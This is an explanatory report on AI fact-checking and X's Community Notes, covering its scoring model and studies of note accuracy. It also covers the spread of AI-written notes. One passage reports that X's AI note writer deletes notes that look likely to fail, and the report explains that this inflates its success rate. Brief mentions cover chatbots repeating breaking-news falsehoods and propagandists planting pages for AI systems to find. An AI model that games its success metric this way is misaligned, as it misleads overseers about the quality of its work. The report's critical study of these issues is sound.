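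A checker's flags are much more likely to be right if people first pick out the posts they doubt. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok judged 49% of the posts false when it reached a true or false verdict. If about that share of such posts is actually false, the 95% checker would be right in about 95% of its flags on them. The same software can therefore be useful to someone who asks about a suspicious post and still be mostly wrong when it flags posts across a whole platform. Platforms could get part of this benefit by checking only posts that users question.

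Adding a second model helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If its mistakes were independent, it would repeat only 5% of the 495,000 wrong flags, or about 25,000, and 78% of the flags both models agreed on would be right. If it repeated half of the wrong flags, only about 27% would be right, even if it confirmed 95% of the correct ones. Yang and Menczer's results suggest that shared mistakes are common, at least in rating sources.

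Showing that a checker clears 99.9% of sound posts would also take a much larger test than the Grok studies. Even if the checker made no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen sound posts, researchers could be only about 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.1%. They would also need to be sure that all 3,000 posts were sound, which is hard when fact-checkers disagree as often as they did over the posts in the Grok study. Most ordinary posts, such as holiday photos, are easier to judge, but a platform most needs to know the error rate on the difficult ones.

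A ranker can soften its mistakes by lowering a post's score slightly instead of flagging it. But it still makes as many mistakes, and in Narayanan's simulation a fairly small cut in visibility could greatly reduce a post's reach.

### When the web has no answer yet

In the first hours of a war or disaster, the web holds rumors, eyewitness posts and propaganda, but little careful reporting. An AI system that searches the web then can only choose among what is there. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an AFP report, describes users who asked chatbots about the fighting between India and Pakistan that year and received more falsehoods. A month later, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts.

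Web search may have made this worse at first. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), chatbots used to decline some news questions, but by August 2025 they answered every one that NewsGuard asked and had become more prone to repeating falsehoods about breaking news. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, still found false answers about wars and AI-generated images when it tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

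ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated material but answered other questions correctly by citing fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the conflict's first six weeks. Much of an AI system's accuracy about new events may depend on this work. If so, a ranker that drew readers and money away from fact-checkers would make its own judgments less accurate. A shortage of good sources also gives propagandists an opportunity to plant false pages for AI systems to find.

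Waiting won't resolve disputes about values. An AI system may eventually find the lead readings for all forty taps in Eastgate, but well-informed people can still disagree about whether the city should repair the pipes before it lowers taxes. The system can fairly score posts on the subject for accuracy and clarity, but if it also gives higher scores to one side's conclusion, it takes a political position.

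The best sources sometimes agree on a claim that is wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergies should avoid peanuts until the age of three. A randomised trial published in 2015 found that feeding peanut to high-risk infants cut peanut allergy by about 80%, and US guidelines have recommended early feeding since 2017. In 2005, a good AI checker would have marked early feeding as dangerous advice. No test of the checker at the time could have revealed the mistake, because the experts who wrote the answer key would have believed the same thing.

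A platform can act on such a mistake, or on a consensus that is weaker than it looks. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, then stopped in May as more scientists and officials treated a laboratory origin as an open question. A ranker could treat "contradicts most experts today" as a separate category from "false" and penalize it much less. That would let through more bad medical advice, but it would also leave dissenters some chance of reaching the people who could test their claims.

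### Compared with what people use now

Few readers who doubt a post can ask a professional fact-checker. They can search the web, wait for someone else to check it, or go with their instincts, so AI only needs to do better than those options.

NPR and NewsGuard compared AI with web search in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that had spread in the interests of Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

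NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. A page of search results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would click it. Even with that lenient rule for search engines, chatbots failed less often. But the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Google offers no way to turn its summaries off. It objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft, but that doesn't mean it would do better on new ones.

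The test supports using a chatbot to investigate a suspicious story. It offers much less support for automatic ranking, because every story was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of each story beforehand.

Confirming true claims matters too. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Of the doubted posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated just over half true. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish such confirmations, and only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are "True" or "Mostly True".

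AI also covers far more posts than people can. Wack and Warren collected about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post that displayed a Community Note, and the median answer took 59 seconds. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 11% of 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about also drew a request for a Community Note. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* concludes that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against relying on it for individual judgments about fast-moving news or images of conflict.

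Compared with engagement-based ranking, the usual alternative for a feed, even the checker whose flags are only 16% right could be useful. If a platform hid everything this checker flagged, misleading posts would fall from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. Few readers would notice losing one sound post in twenty, but the platform would unfairly hide 495,000 sound posts, about five for every misleading post it hid. With the checker that clears 99.9% of sound posts, it would hide about one sound post for every ten misleading ones.

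## How does Community Notes decide which corrections people see, and how well does it work?

Community Notes asks people whether a short correction, called a note, is helpful, whereas an AI checker has to work out whether a claim is true. Twitter (now X) launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. At first a note appeared publicly if most of its raters approved, so the political side with more raters could decide. In March 2022 the company replaced majority rule with an algorithm based on agreement among people who usually disagree, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), and X still uses the same core.

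### From proposal to display

Anyone on X can request a note on a post, but only contributors, who are volunteers with a verified phone number, can write or rate one. New contributors can rate notes but can't write them until their "rating impact" reaches 5, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. This score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't.

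Suppose a contributor adds a note to the Eastgate water company's post: "The city's tests last month found lead above the legal limit at three of forty taps," with a link to the results. Other contributors rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. The note's status is Needs More Ratings, and the public can't see it yet.

Every hour, X's software recalculates the scores of about 3 million notes from the ratings of about 1.5 million people, as Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*. If a note passes all the tests, X holds it for another 30 to 60 minutes, then gives it Helpful status and shows it to everyone under the post. New ratings can still take it down until X locks its status, two weeks after the contributor wrote it.

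### The model

For each contributor u and note n, the software predicts a rating:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the same for every rating and reflects how generous contributors are overall.
- i_u is higher for a person who tends to rate notes favorably, whatever their subject.
- f_u is the rater factor, a number that represents the person's viewpoint, and f_n is the matching number for the note. When both have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.
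- i_n is the note's helpfulness score. It measures the approval that neither the raters' generosity nor their viewpoints explain.

The software starts with nothing but the ratings. It has to estimate about nine million other numbers, and it picks the ones that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 × (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The first sum is the prediction error. The other terms penalize large values, which keeps a few ratings from producing extreme estimates. Because the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the factors, the model tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint, and i_n, the note's own term, accounts for the rest. The software is given no political labels for users. It assigns similar factors to people who rate the same notes the same way, and the resulting scale mostly resembles a left-right divide.

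To be shown, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. Both thresholds still applied in the core model that Laprevotte described in November 2026.

An example without the penalties shows how this differs from a vote. Let μ be 0.3 and every i_u be 0, and give each rater a factor of either +1 or −1. Everyone on the plus side gives note A a 1, and everyone on the minus side gives it a 0. The model fits these ratings exactly when:

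0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5. X keeps the note hidden. It would stay hidden even if 90 of its 100 raters were on the plus side and rated it helpful, because the equations don't depend on how many people are on each side.

Note B averages 0.8 on both sides, which gives it an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0, so X shows it. Note A would have won a simple vote with its average of 0.90.

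In this example, i_n is always the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus 0.3. The table adds two notes that fall close to the threshold.

| Note | Plus side's average | Minus side's average | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Hidden |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | Shown |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Shown |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Hidden |

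Note C passes even though most of the minus side may dislike it, so the rule does not require full agreement. But a side that is hostile enough can block a note that everyone on the other side supports.

### Good notes with too few ratings

The penalties also make a note wait. Laprevotte works out that they have about the same effect as adding nine neutral ratings to every note:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

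Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average approval left over after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint. For note B, r is 0.5. Its i_n is only 0.26 after 10 ratings and 0.35 after 20, and reaches 0.40 at the 36th, even if raters' opinion of the note hasn't changed since the first rating.

This delay makes it harder for a few friends, or a few lucky early ratings, to get a note displayed. But many notes never get the ratings they need. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and looked at about 530,000 notes that went unpublished only because their helpfulness score, i_n, was too low. About a third of them (178,783) had ratings that were good enough, but too few of them. Among those at least six months old, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day, and 69% received none after their third.

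### Whose ratings count

X filters the raters as well. Under its Community Notes documentation from September 2024, a contributor has to rate at least ten notes before any of those ratings count. The software then scores the notes in two rounds. After the first, it compares each person's ratings with the outcomes and drops anyone with a helpfulness score below 0.66, which roughly means people who matched the outcome less than two-thirds of the time. It also drops people whose own notes do badly:

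Author score = share of notes rated Helpful − 5 × share rated Not Helpful

A contributor's ratings count toward the final result only if this score is at least zero. A contributor with 10% of notes rated Helpful and 3% rated Not Helpful scores 0.10 − (5 × 0.03) = −0.05, which is too low. Further tests require a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings. X also runs separate versions of the model for some topics and groups of users.

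Most people rate a note because they came across the post, so those who rate notes on political posts tend to have a view already. X therefore shows contributors some notes at random and marks the resulting ratings "population-sampled" in its public data. Laprevotte used these ratings as an independent check on the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026. Of the ratings that were either Helpful or Not Helpful, 91% were Helpful. But these raters are still volunteers and may differ from the people who read the notes.

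Filtering raters by how well they match the outcome has a serious drawback, because it can exclude people who were right. Suppose a water chemist rates 100 notes and disagrees with the eventual outcome on 40 of them. Her score is about 0.60, so the software drops her. It would drop her even if she had been right about all 40, because its only measure of accuracy is the outcome itself.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that contributors had adapted to this. After Twitter introduced rating impact in September 2022, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their predicted agreement with a note and their actual rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also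 attracted fewer notes compared with other topics.

The drop in correlation may mean that contributors were guessing what the majority would say, or that they had become fairer, as Twitter wanted. Elon Musk also bought the company that October, and the site changed in many other ways. Long-standing raters changed more than new ones, which is consistent with the policy having an effect but doesn't prove it. X tries to prevent outright copying by counting only ratings given before a note's status was public.

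Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with others. Their method estimates how a person usually rates, given the note and that person's viewpoint, and gives more weight to people whose ratings vary less around that estimate. The chemist could therefore keep her influence while disagreeing with the majority. In tests on past data, the method predicted new ratings better than X's. A stubborn partisan could also score well on consistency, though the model's viewpoint term should account for much of that.

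### Disagreements the model can't see

A single number for each rater's viewpoint can represent only one kind of disagreement. Two conservatives might vote the same way, while one trusts the health department and the other thinks it lies. A note that both find helpful appeals to people who disagree about the department, but the model treats them as having the same viewpoint.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, using two factors per person. The first factor was the political divide between left and right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions. Adding the second factor improved predictions of unseen ratings, but adding a third helped little.

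They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second factor, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, since i_n was low in both versions of the model. Adding a second factor wouldn't necessarily get them published, because X might publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both divides.

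Notes in small languages seem to have too few raters. X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, which suggests that the algorithm treats Greek notes no worse than others once enough people rate them. Hindi was the only language that stayed below the global rate after this adjustment.

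### Are the notes accurate, and do they work?

In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers recalls that on polarizing topics such as COVID-19, the team wanted notes that people who normally disagree would find helpful.

The best-known test of the notes' accuracy, led from the University of California San Diego, examined a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines written in the year after December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that they found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. Only 7% cited sources of low credibility.

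Given the sample size, the true share of notes that are fully accurate is probably between 94% and 99%. That is impressive for anonymous volunteers, and it suggests that the two sides seldom agree on something false, at least about vaccines. By 2023, contributors had plenty of published research to cite, which they rarely have for a breaking story. The test also didn't measure how many false posts had no note.

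The effect of notes is harder to measure, because nobody can see how a post would have spread without one. Twitter ran an experiment when it introduced the system and reported that people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post. That figure doesn't measure the change in the post's total spread, since each repost that a note prevents would have reached other people who might have reposted the post too.

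Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the total effect of notes in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,753 received a public note. They matched each of these 6,753 with a combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, chosen so that views, likes, replies and reposts had grown in the same way until the note went up. They then compared the two over the next 48 hours.

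| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The two columns differ because most reposts happen before a note appears. Without a note, the average post would have had 2,230 reposts, but only about 556 of these, a quarter, were still to come when the note appeared. The note prevented 254 of those 556, or 45.7%. Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, which is how rumors often travel.

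As a check, Slaughter and colleagues treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. The comparison could still be misleading if posts whose notes failed tend to be more divisive and spread differently later.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found a larger effect than Slaughter and colleagues did. It examined 237,677 posts, reposted more than 431 million times in total, and estimated that showing notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62.0%. The method assumes that posts with and without notes would otherwise have followed parallel paths, which is a stronger assumption than Slaughter and colleagues needed. Both results suggest that notes greatly reduce any further spread after they appear.

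Chuai and colleagues also found that a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103.4%. If 10% of authors would have deleted such a post anyway, about 18% would do so with a note. Authors don't seem to become more careful afterwards, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

### Late, missing and disappearing notes

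A note that appears within 12 hours cuts a post's reposts by about 50%, and one that appears after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues' summary of the research. Most notes take longer than 12 hours to appear. In a year of X's data, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours, which is higher than the median because some notes take days.

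Community Notes does worse in emergencies. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, de la Fuente and colleagues also sampled high-engagement false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% ever received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, by which time people had already decided whether to evacuate.

X added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, in November 2025 to speed up publication. It can publish notes with fewer ratings once the core model has initially evaluated them. Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. The measures include support and opposition on each side, so a note still needs support from both.

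Laprevotte tested this rule on the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule would have added 35,945 more, and random raters rated these Helpful about as often as the notes that X published and the rule rejected (86% against 87%). But when X and the rule both published a note, the rule would have done so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note displayed. Because the test replayed old data, it can't show how people would have rated the extra notes after seeing them in public.

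Most notes never appear. As of October 2026, 88% of notes were stuck at Needs More Ratings, a share that had hardly changed in three years, according to *Briefing* (DiResta and the staff of the publication Indicator, 2026). X's own AI software now writes more than half of the notes that reach Helpful status, but those notes still depend on human raters.

The 91,670 published notes average about 313 a day. If even 1% of X's roughly 100 million daily posts are misleading, that is one new note for about every 3,200 misleading posts. X increases coverage by attaching the same note to other posts with the same image, video or link, and misleading posts that few people see may not need a note. Even so, Community Notes corrects some prominent posts but covers too few to rate the quality of a whole feed.

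Displayed notes can also disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes that had appeared publicly by mid-2024 later lost their Helpful status. Notes about health or politics were more likely to lose it, as were notes on posts by influential users. Many more people rated a note once it was public, and support grew among those who usually agreed with its author but fell among those who usually disagreed. Some of the early agreement may have existed only because few opponents had seen the note.

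### The Los Angeles election

On June 3, 2026, the night after the primary election for mayor of Los Angeles, the Associated Press's automated feed updated the totals for some candidates a minute before the others. A screenshot taken in that minute seemed to show about 24,000 new votes and none for Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate. Pratt actually received 21,870 votes in that update, more than either of his main rivals, as McCullough (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero votes*.

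The claim was easy to check. The county's figures were public, and Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in the Trump administration, reviewed the records and called the claim false. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status.

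Nearly all the notes had plenty of ratings, so a shortage of ratings can't explain this. A public tracking tool classed them as having no consensus, meaning that the raters were deadlocked. Like note D, they probably had strong support on one side and too little on the other. In the simplified model, if everyone on one side rates a note Helpful and nobody uses the middle option, the other side can block it when more than 60% of its raters choose Not Helpful. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can act as a veto on a basic fact-check.

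She collected the data on June 10, before X had locked the notes' status, so a few notes may have appeared later. By then the rumor had spread from anonymous accounts to the president. It is also hard to know why people rated the notes as they did. Some may have believed the rumor, and others may have known it was false but disliked a note that helped the other side. Raters tend to be people who saw the posts in their feeds, and many of these people were probably Pratt's supporters.

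Grok eventually did somewhat better. At first it described the result as anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. It rejected the claim once it could find corrections online. AI can therefore correct a claim even when voters are deadlocked, if someone has already published the facts, but people who reject the official count have little reason to accept Grok's answer either.

### Why agreement produces both the trust and the gaps

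De la Fuente and colleagues report that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes. Even some people whose posts have received notes support the program. Part of the reason is that a note explains what is wrong with a post and links to a source, unlike a label that only says "false." X also publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so critics can check how a note came to be shown.

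The agreement rule probably matters too, because it hides notes that would anger one side. Suppose X lowered the threshold for i_n from 0.40 to 0.25. A note that everyone on the plus side liked, and that averaged 0.1 on the minus side, would then appear, with an i_n of 0.25 and an f_n of 0.45. The note might well be accurate, but people on the minus side would see a correction that about nine in ten of their own raters had rejected. After seeing a few of those, they might decide that Community Notes was biased too.

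De la Fuente and colleagues refer to this paradox in their title. They think that the better notes can deal with controversial claims, the less people may trust them, so showing more notes would reduce the trust that makes them effective. Nobody has tested this by lowering the threshold for some users and measuring their trust, so the size of the effect is unknown. People might tolerate an occasional unwelcome note from a system they mostly agree with.

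De la Fuente and colleagues found that roughly half of published Community Notes were on culture, lifestyle and other light subjects. Poynter (2024) reports that in the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached Helpful status. Only about 13% of all notes were about the election, and one of the top-rated public notes was about whether French has a word for "toes".

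DiResta built an AI note writer to correct rumors about the midterm elections, and checked each note herself before submitting it. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (October 2026), she writes that requiring consensus makes notes seem more legitimate, but that even well-supported corrections often don't appear on intensely partisan subjects. She still supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking.

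The rule therefore works best on falsehoods that neither party wants to defend, such as scams, fake images and miracle cures. When a post has no note, readers can't tell whether the post is accurate, whether too few people rated a correction, or whether one side voted the correction down. Some may assume that a post without a note is true.

### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta has copied the approach on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, where notes have replaced its fact-checking program in the United States. It is also testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, but had not begun publishing them there as of September 9, 2026, when it updated its public guide, *Community Notes*. As on X, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, and its status can change for two weeks.

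Meta's contributors can rate a note only "helpful" or "not helpful", and must submit ten ratings before their ratings count. Every note must link to a source. Someone whose post gets a note can ask for another review, in which different contributors rate the note while it stays up. Meta also promises that a note won't reduce a post's reach. Fact-checkers in Meta's old program couldn't flag politicians' posts, but contributors can add notes to them.

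Indicator has checked the results twice. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that AFP had checked. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

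Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the US fact-checking program, and that its version is newer than X's. Both sides can be right, since contributors may write many notes about things fact-checkers would ignore. AFP's choices are a reasonable sample of the false claims that professionals thought worth checking, though not a complete list of what matters. X's version also left about four-fifths of those claims without a note.

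The second check covered the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes and used an AI model to find the political ones. He agreed with the model on 90% of the notes he reviewed. About a quarter, 1,669 notes, were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, but many added unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking a fact, which the rule allows because it rewards agreement that a note is helpful, whether or not the note corrects anything.

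Meta says it publishes about 240 notes a day, which is close to Mantzarlis's count. He had to collect the notes from a data feed behind a page that shows only the previous day's notes. Meta told its Oversight Board that it would release data "on par" with X's, which the board took to include ratings and rejected notes, but Meta hasn't done so. Outsiders can therefore study the notes that were published on Meta's apps, but not which accurate notes weren't published or why.

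TikTok started a similar program called Footnotes in the United States in July 2025, with about 80,000 contributors. De la Fuente and colleagues found that, as of late 2025, TikTok had not published the program's algorithm or ratings.

Replacing fact-checkers with notes may also make the notes worse. De la Fuente and colleagues cite research by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita, which found that fact-checkers were the third most common source in notes on X. Notes that cited them appeared about 90 minutes sooner on average. Maldita has an interest in this result, but contributors do need someone to establish the facts before they can link to them.

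## What changes when AI writes most of the notes?

Volunteers have to research each note they write, so most misleading posts never get one. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed increasing the supply by having LLMs write notes alongside people, while people alone would decide which notes the public sees. Three members of X's Community Notes team helped write the paper, and X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

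### How an AI writer gets in

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X screens AI writers. Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can apply to run one, but the software first has to submit 50 trial notes, which X tests automatically. At least 95% need working links, and a classifier has to clear at least 98% of harassment and abuse. The third test uses a small model, ClaimOpinion, to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the bottom fifth of past Helpful notes. None of these tests checks whether a note is true, so the raters have to judge that.

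Once X admits a writer, its daily quota depends on its recent success:

Hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

The quota rises much faster than the hit rate, as the table shows.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

The average human writer has a hit rate of about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to judge. An AI writer with that hit rate would be allowed the minimum of five notes a day, though a writer whose notes suddenly start failing can drop to two.

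Success also determines which posts a writer can see. X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly users suspect them, based on requests for notes and replies such as "@grok is this true?". In June 2026 the smallest feed contained about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. A post needs only one sign of suspicion to enter the largest feed, so posts reach it sooner, at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours for the smallest. To use the largest feed, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days.

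Of the 65 accounts that began the entry process, 32 submitted a note to raters, and 19 of those are still active.

### The Community Writer

X itself built the largest AI writer, Community Writer. It first predicts which posts will end up with a Helpful note, using information such as the post's text, its views and replies, and the author's record with earlier notes. This step discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Some of the discarded posts may be misleading but have too few readers to attract the ten or so ratings that a note needs.

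Two versions of Grok then search the web and X for information about each remaining post. One of them, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data. Each version can write no draft or up to three, and ClaimOpinion picks the best.

Other models then check the draft for reasons to reject it. One is a version of Grok trained on past notes to predict whether raters will find a new one helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third checks screenshots of the post and of the cited pages. If the note describes a photo as old, for example, the same photo has to appear in the source.

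After submitting a note, the software checks its ratings every minute, counting them separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors. If the note looks likely to fail, the software deletes it, sometimes after only three ratings. It can also submit a revised note one or three hours after the first.

The table shows the results for June 2–29, 2026. Each row counts posts, so several drafts for one post count once.

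| Feed | Drafted | Submitted | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 44,346 | 2,480 | 136 |
| **Total** | **239,850** | **40,050** | **3,637** |

One in six of the Community Writer's drafts reached the raters, and about 9% of those became Helpful. Even so, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of Helpful ones. Its notes used only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because a deleted note stops collecting them. This low share is a benefit because raters' time is scarce. X published 86% more Helpful notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, just before AI writers were introduced.

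### Do AI notes beat human ones?

Two outside studies seem to disagree about whether AI or human notes become Helpful more often. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, examined every note written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. AI notes became Helpful about twice as often as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. The human notes became Helpful more often.

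| Comparison | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: share of all notes that became Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street: Helpful share of notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: share that became Helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: the same, using only people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

R Street compared AI and human notes on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users already suspect, while people can write about anything. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading. X doesn't display such notes, as *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) points out, and AI writers can't submit them. Excluding these notes would raise the human success rate to at most 10.9%, which closes only a small part of the gap with AI writers.

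Notes that confirm a post can be useful to other contributors. Wack and Warren found that 27% of the notes on posts that users had asked Grok about were written to confirm the post. An AI writer can't submit a note when it finds that a suspicious post is true.

The second row of the table overstates the success of any writer that deletes failing notes. A writer with 18 Helpful notes and 5 Not Helpful ones has a success rate of 78%. If it had deleted three of the five before they got a verdict, the rate would be 90%, though its writing would be no better. R Street could not tell which models or methods the AI accounts used, so it's unclear how much this affected the result.

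Li and Bakker's first comparison has the opposite problem, because their AI writer usually posted its notes later than the human writers did. X gave the AI access to a post only after enough users had flagged the post, and when both kinds of note appeared on a post, the human note was older 66% of the time. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The scoring model holds back notes with few ratings, so an AI note could have been held back while an equally good human note was shown.

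Li and Bakker examined 108,169 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters near the political center scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters favored them by a similar amount. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. A note needs support from both sides to be displayed, so higher scores from the left may not be enough.

A recalculation using only people who had rated every note on a post gave AI notes a slightly higher score than human notes, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many reached Helpful status was small enough to be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated the two equally in 71% of comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%.

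This is the fairest of the comparisons, and it suggests that a good AI writer is slightly better than the average volunteer but not better than the best ones. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* lists the leading accounts from autumn 2025. The top AI writer had 174 Helpful notes out of 1,143 (15%). The top human had 105 out of 443 (24%), and another human had 53 out of 69 (77%).

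Raters in both studies liked the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, but their most distinctive complaint was that the notes weren't needed. In R Street's example, a note correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Li and Bakker's software had already filtered out 29% of the posts it processed because people were unlikely to find them misleading.

### Who runs the writers

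In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of all visible notes that month, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. R Street also said that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers. It argued that US states should not burden these operators with AI rules, but acknowledged that outsiders couldn't tell who ran the accounts.

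In the autumn, Miller and colleagues published their paper, and X released the Community Writer's code and a list of its accounts. DiResta and Indicator's staff used these to work out who had written which notes. In September 2026, six accounts that X operated had produced more than 90% of all AI-written notes and 55% of all Helpful notes, whether by AI or by people. X labels AI notes as AI-generated on the rating form, but contributors had been rating the company's notes without knowing that X had written them.

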